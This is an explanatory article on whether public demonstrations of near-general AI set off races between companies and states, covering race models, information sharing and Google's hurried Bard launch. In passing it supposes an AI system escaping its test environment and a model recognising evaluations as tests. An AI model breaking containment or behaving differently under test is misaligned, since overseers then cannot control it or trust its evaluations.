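# Do visible demonstrations of near-general AI start a race?

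## What an "AGI Sputnik moment" is and the argument that it starts a race

An "AGI Sputnik moment" is an achievement in artificial intelligence (AI) so striking that the public and governments come to expect human-level machines soon. The name refers to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and to the space race that followed. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the phrase around 2010. It is now used in an argument that a public display of near-general AI would start a race among companies and states, and that this race would make the technology more dangerous and governments would be unable to stop it.

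Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, whereas narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. In the IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) set a stricter standard, requiring a system that can match or exceed human abilities on any task, and they add that researchers have no consensus on what would qualify. A system that writes software and proves theorems as well as an expert, but loses track of any plan longer than a week, might meet the "most tasks" definition but would fail the "any task" one. Two people could therefore watch the same demonstration, agree on what the system did, and still disagree about how near AGI is.

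A proto-AGI system represents dramatic but partial progress toward human-level general AI. The term comes from *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, by Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who were then both developing OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. A capability demonstration is a public event that shows what an AI system can do, whether or not the developer releases the system. Racing means going faster and accepting more risk than one otherwise would, to avoid finishing behind a rival. For example, a company is racing if it hires more engineers because a competitor has pulled ahead and drops a month of safety tests to catch up, but not if it hires them because its customers are spending more.

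### Origin of the phrase

The entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, credits the phrase to a 2011 interview with Goertzel. He had used it the previous October in a blog post about the cost of building AGI, *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* (Goertzel, 2010). He had just finished a 900-page book on the design behind OpenCog and estimated that his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of that design. He calculated that a team of 33 people in the United States would need about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with roughly a small child's general abilities, which people could then teach. In a cheaper country, the total might fall to $10 million.

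Goertzel knew people with that kind of money, and many were interested. But a careful investor would ask an AI expert at the local university, who would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel concluded that, barring luck, only an "amazing demo of AGI functionality" would attract the money. He thought such a demo would make people take AGI seriously, as Sputnik had done for space flight, and bring funding to OpenCog and many other AGI projects. But he also recognized that he needed serious funding to build the demo.

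The phrase originally expressed Goertzel's hope for much the same mechanism that others came to fear. One reader commented that they were glad the money was missing, because nobody had yet worked out how to make such a system safe. Another asked about terrorists who might use the published design. Goertzel replied that the "good guys" had the chance to get there first and build a benevolent AGI that would hold back malevolent ones, which is already a reason to hurry.

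According to LessWrong, Goertzel also expected the investment after such a moment to put computer-science approaches to AGI ahead of rivals such as brain simulation. The entry adds that the analogy requires only an event that convinces non-specialists that AGI is practical, not government money.

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt defined an AGI Sputnik moment as a technological achievement that makes it "broadly evident to the public and policy makers" that "highly functional and useful human-level AGI" is possible in the short to medium term, moving it from science fiction into reality. The intended audience was now voters and officials, where in 2010 it had been investors. Goertzel and Pitt also used the moment to divide two periods in which a government might try to ban AGI research.

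Under this definition, whether a Sputnik moment has occurred depends on what people believe. A system could be very close to AGI without producing one if only a few specialists understood what it was. The belief could also be mistaken. Goertzel and Pitt consider a case in which the moment proves "largely illusory" because the remaining path to AGI runs into severe technical bottlenecks. The definition also assumes that belief changes at one identifiable point, which would be hard to pick out if the public were convinced gradually, over a dozen product releases.

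### Demonstrations, warning shots, launches and secrets

A capability demonstration gives observers evidence of what AI can do. People easily confuse it with warning shots, ordinary product launches and secret advances. A warning shot is an event that shows harm or loss of control, such as a system damaging property or ignoring an order to stop. An ordinary product launch offers customers something to use and may reveal nothing new about what is possible, but it is also a demonstration if the product does something observers had thought out of reach. A secret advance changes what one developer can do without changing anyone else's beliefs, at least until someone leaks it.

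In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. The match was a pure demonstration of capability, since it was public, the result was unambiguous and nobody came to harm. LessWrong classes it as a "narrow AI Sputnik moment". The victory showed that a machine could outplay any human at chess, but it gave the public little reason to expect a machine that could also run an office or do research. An AGI Sputnik moment therefore requires an impressive feat that observers also take as a sign of general ability.

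A model that its developer announces but withholds is harder to classify. OpenAI did something close to this in February 2019, when it published samples of writing from its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The announcement counts as a demonstration because rivals learned that the feat was possible and who had managed it, even though there was no product to buy. However, they could not examine the full system and had to decide how far to trust the developer's account. If the developer says it is withholding the model because it is dangerous, the announcement is also a warning, but it is not a warning shot in the sense used here because no harm or loss of control has occurred.

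An accident during testing can be both a warning shot and a demonstration of capability. Suppose a system breaks out of its test environment and disrupts computers elsewhere. If the developer discloses the accident, it is a warning shot because the developer lost control, but it is also evidence of capability because breaking out took skill. A regulator might see a reason to halt the work, while a competitor might see proof that the developer is ahead. In such mixed cases, the lesson each observer draws matters more than the label. If the developer hides the accident, neither observer learns anything, and it belongs with the secret advances.

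### The argument in four steps

Goertzel and Pitt wrote mostly about how to make AGI systems friendlier to people. They used the Sputnik moment in one section to argue that governments were unlikely to ban AGI. Other writers of the same years gave reasons to expect a race and to think it dangerous. Together their claims form a four-step argument, and a critic can accept some steps and reject others.

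1. The demonstration changes what rivals believe. They may learn that something is feasible, that it is near, or that a particular competitor leads. These are separate lessons. An investor who had thought AGI centuries away would learn mostly about feasibility and nearness. A laboratory already working on the same problem may have been sure of both, and would learn only that it is behind. A sceptic can object that well-informed rivals knew everything already, or that they will dismiss the demonstration as a stunt.

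2. Rivals respond by going faster. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that humanity might choose to restrict or slow advanced AI in order to reduce risk. Against this, Shulman (2011) pointed out that a lead in AI might translate into overwhelming military advantage, so that an arms race could change the incentives of states. Companies have a commercial version of the same motive. But a rival that sees itself far behind might also give up, seek an agreement with the leader, or wait and copy the result cheaply.

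3. Going faster costs safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. If that AI will be very powerful, each team has an incentive to finish first, even at the price of skimping on precautions. The Foundational Research Institute (2013), a group that studied long-term risks, added that international hostility could worsen errors of judgment as well as risk-taking. It also wondered whether to publicise the idea of an AI arms race at all, since talk of a race might speed one up. The step fails if safety work and speed do not compete for the same time and money. Goertzel and Pitt themselves expected that once AGI research showed more exciting results, the extra funding would reach research on AGI ethics too.

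4. Attempts at restraint then fail. Goertzel and Pitt argued that some states would press on while others negotiated, and that nobody could effectively monitor a ban. A critic may answer that a demonstration frightens people as well as exciting them, and that fear can produce rules.

The argument needs all four steps to hold, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them. For illustration, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41%. The outcome also depends on which step fails. If the third step fails, there is still a race, but it is no more dangerous than slower development would have been. The fourth step could hold without the other three, since restraint might fail simply because AI is profitable, in which case the demonstration would not be the cause.

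### Acting before the moment

The second half of the dilemma is that before a Sputnik moment, when restrictions on AGI research would meet less resistance, officials do not know what to restrict. They would have to recognise a precursor of AGI while it still looks like ordinary software, and Goertzel and Pitt held that no rule could separate the two clearly enough for policy. After the moment, officials can see what they want to control, but by then states and companies want it too much to give it up.

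A government could escape the dilemma if it had either a usable test for proto-AGI systems before a demonstration or a form of restraint that still works after one. Goertzel and Pitt expected neither. They advised starting serious AGI development early, while slower computers and cruder software tools would keep progress gradual, and working out the ethics alongside it. Otherwise, they warned, parties with little concern for ethics could later rush ahead on better hardware. This advice suited two people who were building an AGI system and looking for funds, although that does not make it wrong.

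### The Vicarious discussion

An early example of the worry appeared on LessWrong a few months after the paper. In August the Californian start-up Vicarious announced in a press release that it had raised $15 million (Good Ventures, 2012). Good Ventures, an investment firm set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led the investment. Vicarious had developed a system for interpreting photographs and videos, and its stated aim was software that could think and learn like a human.

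In the opening post of the forum thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a user asked what would happen if this investment set off others. They imagined $450 million going to similar projects over ten years, with a third of it spent on basic research into AGI capabilities. At $100,000 per person-year, that third would fund about 1,500 person-years of work. The user, who admitted to being very scared, thought that any project that could show something resembling progress would easily raise money for a few hundred more, and that nothing in the arrangement would reward safety.

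This is the first half of the four-step argument, with a funding round in place of the demonstration that Goertzel had expected to attract funding. Vicarious had not shown the public anything close to AGI, but other investors might be persuaded by the fact that rich and well-regarded people had put money in.

In reply, one commenter estimated that perhaps 150,000 person-years had already gone into AI, with around 10,000 researchers adding another 10,000 every year. By comparison, 1,500 was small unless private AGI projects were about a hundred times as productive as academic ones, which the commenter found implausible. Another called the comparison misleading because most AI research had little to do with AGI. A third thought the money might be diverted, as nanotechnology funding had been when grants for molecule-sized robots ended up paying for chemistry.

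Readers disagreed about whether Vicarious was an AGI company. In a separate thread about the same investment, *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, one commenter guessed that it had a good narrow vision system and was not aiming at AGI. Another complained that the name of its main invention, the "Recursive Cortical Network", explained nothing. The company's co-founder Dileep George had told a reporter that commercial products were still several years off. These readers were technically minded and followed the question closely, but they could not settle it from the public facts, and a regulator looking for precursors of AGI in 2012 would have had the same trouble.

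Some of the proposed remedies could themselves have fed a race. One commenter in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* suggested that 100,000 programmers pledge to build a free, safer AGI in competition with any company that started without proper precautions. The commenter argued that the threat of losing their investment would force companies to be careful, but conceded that the volunteers might also rush in order to win. The commenter also considered patenting every conceivable AGI design and refusing to license any, but saw that this could feed an arms race too, because anyone determined to build AGI would have to outdo the patented ideas.

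Google later bought Vicarious. Goertzel reports in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that George now leads an AGI research programme at the Astera Institute, with more than $1 billion committed. That is more than twice the total investment that had frightened the forum user in 2012.

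## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous

A capability demonstration shows rivals how far the demonstrator has got. Researchers have mostly used formal models to study whether that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In these models, each team weighs its chance of winning against its chance of causing a disaster. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger rises when teams learn their own capabilities, and often rises again when they learn each other's. In later models, learning each other's capabilities adds danger only if a small lead is almost sure to win. In a model from September 2026, secrecy is a greater problem than knowing a rival's capability, because it makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

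### How the 2013 model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

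A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that will rarely be enough to overtake a more able team, but if μ is 0.4, a completely reckless team beats even the most able team that is completely careful.

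Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, because its own success is worth s on average and a rival's is worth (1 − e)s. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

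If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A capable team takes more precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has little to lose by skimping on them, since it can win only if the others are weaker still. In this equilibrium the most capable team always wins, and it is dangerous only when its capability is low.

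### Why a close runner-up makes the leader take risks

When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the runner-up 1.3, so the gap Δ is 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.2. The runner-up's payoff is about s − 0.2 if it does this and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win.

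The runner-up therefore gains from overtaking only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the runner-up had a capability of only 0.7, the gap would be 0.8 and the chance of disaster 20%. Once the gap is as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

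The runner-up loses in this equilibrium, and any disaster comes from the leader. A leader that did not know the runner-up's capability would not know how much safety to give up, and a leader that was far ahead would give up none.

This also explains why public information tends to be worse than private information when ability matters a lot. With private information, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all n teams are weak. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public information, a risky winner requires only that two teams be close in ability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

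The full formulas are as follows, with k standing for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

### Worked examples

Putting numbers into these formulas gives very different answers for different races.

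| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm.

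With milder enmity (e = 0.5) and μ = 0.4, every race is dangerous, but public information is safer than private. The leader's average capability is 0.27. Under private information, it sets its safety level at two-thirds of its capability, so average safety is 0.18 and the risk is 82%. Under public information, it sets its safety level at twice the capability gap, which averages 0.13, so average safety is 0.27 and the risk is 73%. The runner-up gets half the full value if the leader succeeds, so even a modest gap makes it give up. The formulas give the same ordering whenever e is below 1 and μ is below e.

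Adding teams can raise the risk more than making capabilities public. In the first example, going from private to public information adds 8 percentage points to the risk. Going from two teams to five, with public information throughout, adds 25 points, from 42% to 67%. With five teams, making capabilities public hardly changes the risk.

Even this result depends on the parameter values. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 10% to 22%, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. But it lowers the risk under private information from 3% to 1%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

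Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share what they know in races where enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than ability. Where ability or enmity is high, they would have teams keep their knowledge secret, although they noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They also favoured merging teams.

### If the better team may still lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), which one user wrote largely with Nuño Sempere, attributes the race to the bottom to this assumption. If a rival is just ahead, a team can win the whole prize by moving a little of its budget from safety to capabilities. The move is always worth making because it gains so much for so little extra danger. The post pictures the payoffs as a surface with a cliff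 along the line where the two teams are level.

The post then removes the cliff by letting each team's chance of winning vary smoothly with its effort. In this version, a team should move resources from safety to capabilities only if

A developer gains by giving up some safety for a better chance of winning if the proportional fall in its chance of a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than its proportional expected loss if the rival wins.

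Suppose that shifting budget away from safety would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative rise of 10%, and lower its chance of a safe result from 80% to 76%, a relative fall of 5%. The ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.5. If the rival is equally careful and its success would be worth 70% as much to the team as its own, the expected loss is 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the team should leave its safety budget alone. If the rival's success would be worth only 20% as much, the loss is 0.8 and the team should cut safety.

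A team's best choice also depends on how cautious its rival is. If the rival is much more cautious, the team may do best to put more effort into safety and let the rival win. The post also considers a reckless rival. After a reader's correction to the algebra, that example implies that a team that does not mind who builds a safe AI should begin to copy the rival's recklessness only if its starting chance of winning is below 25%.

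One commenter concluded that more information is probably not a problem for real AI teams. Teams are unsure who will win, and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value, so falling slightly behind mostly does not cause a sharp drop in payoff. Another thought the real trouble was that spending on capabilities brings teams money and power throughout development. They suggested modelling this as hundreds of rounds, with a team's gains in each round proportional to that spending. A company in that position has a reason to neglect safety even if it never learns anything about its rivals.

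Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, worked out what happens to the information hazard when luck plays a part. They kept most of the 2013 set-up, with two states in place of n teams, and replaced the certain win with a probability:

probability that i wins = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably a lead leads to victory. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, about 65% at m = 6 and over 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to the 2013 model.

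When decisiveness (m) is very low, neither state takes any risk, because cutting corners gains them almost nothing. As m rises, private information is at first the most dangerous condition. With μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the most dangerous only above about m = 6. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

The order changes because states that know each other's capability adjust more sharply. If a small lead no longer guarantees victory, two states that know they are nearly level gain much less by cutting safety, so both quickly raise it. Two states that know they are far apart compete less anyway. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability might be in either position, so it raises its safety more slowly.

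In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI labs regularly published their capability results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how much more the labs would have spent on safety without rivals. The three researchers also warned readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper about a possible moratorium on superintelligence, uses a similar smooth contest, in which technological uncertainty makes the front-runner's advantage less clear-cut.

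Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their argument with four historical cases, including Sputnik. They classed the space race as a case of public information with a small gap. Each side knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had given the American one low priority. He raised its priority after the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the United States put a satellite into orbit in January 1958, after a failed attempt in December.

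In the missile race of the same years, capabilities were private and the gap between the two sides appeared large. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles without backing up the claim, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret during the 1970s and 1980s without setting off a race. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most weaker states, knowing how far behind they are, do not try to catch up.

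The three researchers chose these cases to illustrate a model they already had, and the evidence is mostly about speed. A satellite launched in four months is evidence of haste, but not necessarily of much danger to third parties. The missile case is still relevant to AI announcements, because a rival that cannot check an impressive claim may overestimate the gap and rush to close it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing state also runs dangerous tests, each state gains less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. In the no-information case with enmity at 0.9, safety falls by 45% if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. The loser's risk matters for AI because teams that are behind may be the least careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026),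 people who played a simplified race developed less safely when they fell behind.

### Christiano's case for sharing

The formal models leave out most of what people do with information about AI, including deciding how dangerous a system is and what precautions it needs. Paul Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that this use matters more than comparison with rivals. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had helped start ARC Evals, a group that tests what AI systems can do and was later renamed METR. The essay defends publishing test results, evaluation methods and descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly.

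Christiano mainly argues that people who underestimate AI systems will protect themselves too little. A developer may secure a model poorly because it thinks a thief could do little with it. It may also trust a test that the model has recognized as a test, because it assumes the model can't tell tests from the real world. Governments also respond largely to what AI systems can do, and unless there is a dramatic accident, someone has to tell them what that is. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

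The cost is that investors and researchers may go faster, but Christiano gave several reasons to think this cost small:

- People who build language models already have a good sense of what they can do. Published results mostly inform outsiders, including officials.
- Many people are already scaling up AI as fast as they can. Extra enthusiasm runs into shortages of computing hardware and trained scientists.
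- Investment that arrives early uses up easy improvements, so progress is slower later. Time gained later is also worth more, because researchers will have more capable systems to study and governments will be paying more attention.

Christiano illustrated the last point with rough numbers. Speeding up AI by one day now might slow it by half a day later. If a day later is worth two days now, the two effects cancel out. Without that later slowdown, society loses the full day. Christiano's wild guess, as the essay describes it, was that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

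No measurement supports that ratio, and Christiano acknowledged that the position was controversial among people worried about AI risk. The argument about insiders is stronger. If leading labs already know roughly what their rivals can do, publishing test results will not change the race between them much, and the 2013 model's comparison between private and public information matters much less in practice. But the same argument implies that a demonstration will have its largest effect on people outside the field, including some with wealth or military power.

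Christiano was defending information from careful evaluations, which report failures as well as successes. A company staging a demonstration picks the tasks its system does well, so the demonstration may impress investors as much as an evaluation would while giving a regulator much less information about which precautions are needed.

### Hidden progress and mutual pacing

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch what a rival does and respond, so they can also use information to check that the rival is holding back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) studied when two profit-seeking firms would choose pacing, which means holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match. Their paper followed public calls for pacing by the heads of several American AI companies.

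In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood never falls as the gap between capability and safety research grows. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

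The outcome depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a permanent race, starting from the safety level, worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk. Fudenberg and Koh found three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. The danger is too small to outweigh the extra profit both firms make by growing faster together.
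- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about simply by slowing down, because the other may carry on racing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is then so great that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

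With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing.

These results assume that each firm can always see the other's capability. In practice, AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. The lead remains even if the rival then races too.

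Pacing fails at a low effective hazard whatever the delay, and it can survive any delay at a high one. In between, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the safety level, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, measured in the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Firms that see only the moderate danger can therefore tolerate about a seventh as much secrecy.

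Fudenberg and Koh concluded that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their research. This is close to the opposite of the 2013 result because the timing differs. A team that chooses only once can use knowledge of its rival only to work out how much safety it must give up. If a firm can respond later, it can also use that knowledge to catch a rival breaking an understanding, which gives the rival a reason to keep it. Transparency does not guarantee restraint, because racing remains an equilibrium in the middle region even when each firm sees everything.

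*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that transparency can even do harm if firms distrust each other. In its model, each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and will never stop. Stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may continue forever, making disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance (odds of 0.09 to 1) that its rival is rational. If news about a rival takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop simultaneously. If news arrives somewhat faster, that equilibrium disappears, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile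 only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, although a large one would help.

### Which assumptions fit a public demonstration

These models fix the set of teams and vary how much the teams know about who is ahead. None of them exactly describes an AGI Sputnik moment, because a demonstration also shows people that something is possible and may bring new teams into the race.

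Learning that near-general AI is feasible resembles moving away from the no-information case. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case roughly described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A convincing demonstration would remove much of that uncertainty. In the example with two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, moving from no information to public information raises the risk from 0% to 42%, a much bigger change than moving from private to public information.

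In the models, public information means that every team's capability is known, but a single demonstration reveals only one team's. The demonstrator still does not know how close its rivals are, so it cannot tell whether it can be careful without being overtaken. Its rivals can compare themselves with it, and those far behind may give up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a trailing competitor that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones.

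A demonstration could also make the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending on the bomb rose sharply. If an AI demonstration reveals which approach works, rivals can stop searching and start scaling it up. The race would then move toward the conditions in which public information is most dangerous. A demonstration that reveals the result but not the method would have less of this effect.

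New entrants may matter most. In the example with μ = 2 and maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% even if nobody learns anything about capabilities. Making all capabilities public then adds only 7 percentage points. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes. The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

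These results probably overstate the effect of a typical newcomer. The 2013 model gives every team the same chance of being highly capable, whereas a start-up founded after a demonstration begins well behind. When every team's capability is public, a new team changes the leader's behaviour only if it becomes the runner-up. A hundred small start-ups might therefore add less danger than one government or one very rich company that had stayed out. But a demonstration attracts new money as well as new teams, and the result about spreading resources over more firms assumes that total resources stay the same.

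The effect also depends on whether the demonstration comes as a surprise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms in the middle region pace as long as each sees the other pacing, and race once either discovers that the other has stopped. A company that suddenly shows a system far beyond anything it has disclosed reveals to its rivals that it has stopped pacing. If it had reported its progress monthly, or let an evaluator do so, it could not have built up a hidden lead. A demonstration might also persuade both firms that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought. They would then act on a higher effective hazard, which could take them out of the region where pacing is impossible.

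## How AI companies respond to a rival's demonstration

According to the race argument, a company will respond to a rival's demonstration by speeding up, and will give up some safety to do so. Companies do often speed up. Google and OpenAI have each moved staff and resources onto their chatbots within weeks of the other's success. The evidence that safety suffered is strong only for Google in early 2023, and the dangers there were false, biased or harmful answers, which are much less serious than losing control of a powerful AI.

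### What would count as evidence

AI companies release new models so often that almost every release follows a rival's, so nobody can infer from the order of two launches that the second was a response to the first. Better evidence is a change that a company would probably not have made without the rival's demonstration, such as bringing a launch forward, shortening a test or relaxing a safety rule. A document or a witness also needs to connect the change to the demonstration.

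After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Because Altman controlled the schedule and named DeepSeek's model as the cause, his post is evidence that R1 led OpenAI to speed up its plans. It is not evidence that OpenAI reduced its safety work, because a company can also launch earlier by working longer hours or dropping other projects.

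Witnesses also have interests that can bias their accounts. An executive whose company faces lawsuits has a reason to deny that it rushed, and an employee who leaks a document may have just lost an argument about its contents. Documents from the time are stronger evidence than later recollections, and so are admissions that embarrass the speaker.

### ChatGPT and Google's alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a chatbot that could rival it, LaMDA, but offered it to only a small number of people. Four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the Google executive Zoubin Ghahramani said in an interview that Google did not yet want to let people mass-produce material without controls, and that he did not think it would be responsible for Google to drive that (Fortune, 2023).

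ChatGPT was itself a hurried product. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that an OpenAI executive told staff in mid-November to release a free chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some staff because the company had spent the year working toward GPT-4, a more advanced model.

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, according to a New York Times report carried by the Khaleej Times in January 2023. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had largely stayed away since 2019, came back for several meetings. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported that the company had also moved people from research and from trust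 and safety to work on AI products.

The January report says that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", or internal emergency. Pichai later denied in an interview that he had declared it himself (The New York Times, *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, 2023). But someone in management almost certainly told employees to shift time and resources to AI.

Google changed its safety reviews as well as its product plans. New York Times reporters saw a slide presentation describing a fast-track "Green Lane" process, which pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search chatbot, but for other products the company would try to curb problems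 such as hateful or false content rather than prevent them.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reports that in December 2022, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told reviewers that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product on several kinds of readiness. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, rather than the 99% reviewers had been thinking of.

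Google then asked employees to test its new chatbot, Bard. One found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had said Bard was not ready. Google opened Bard to the public later that month and called it an "experiment".

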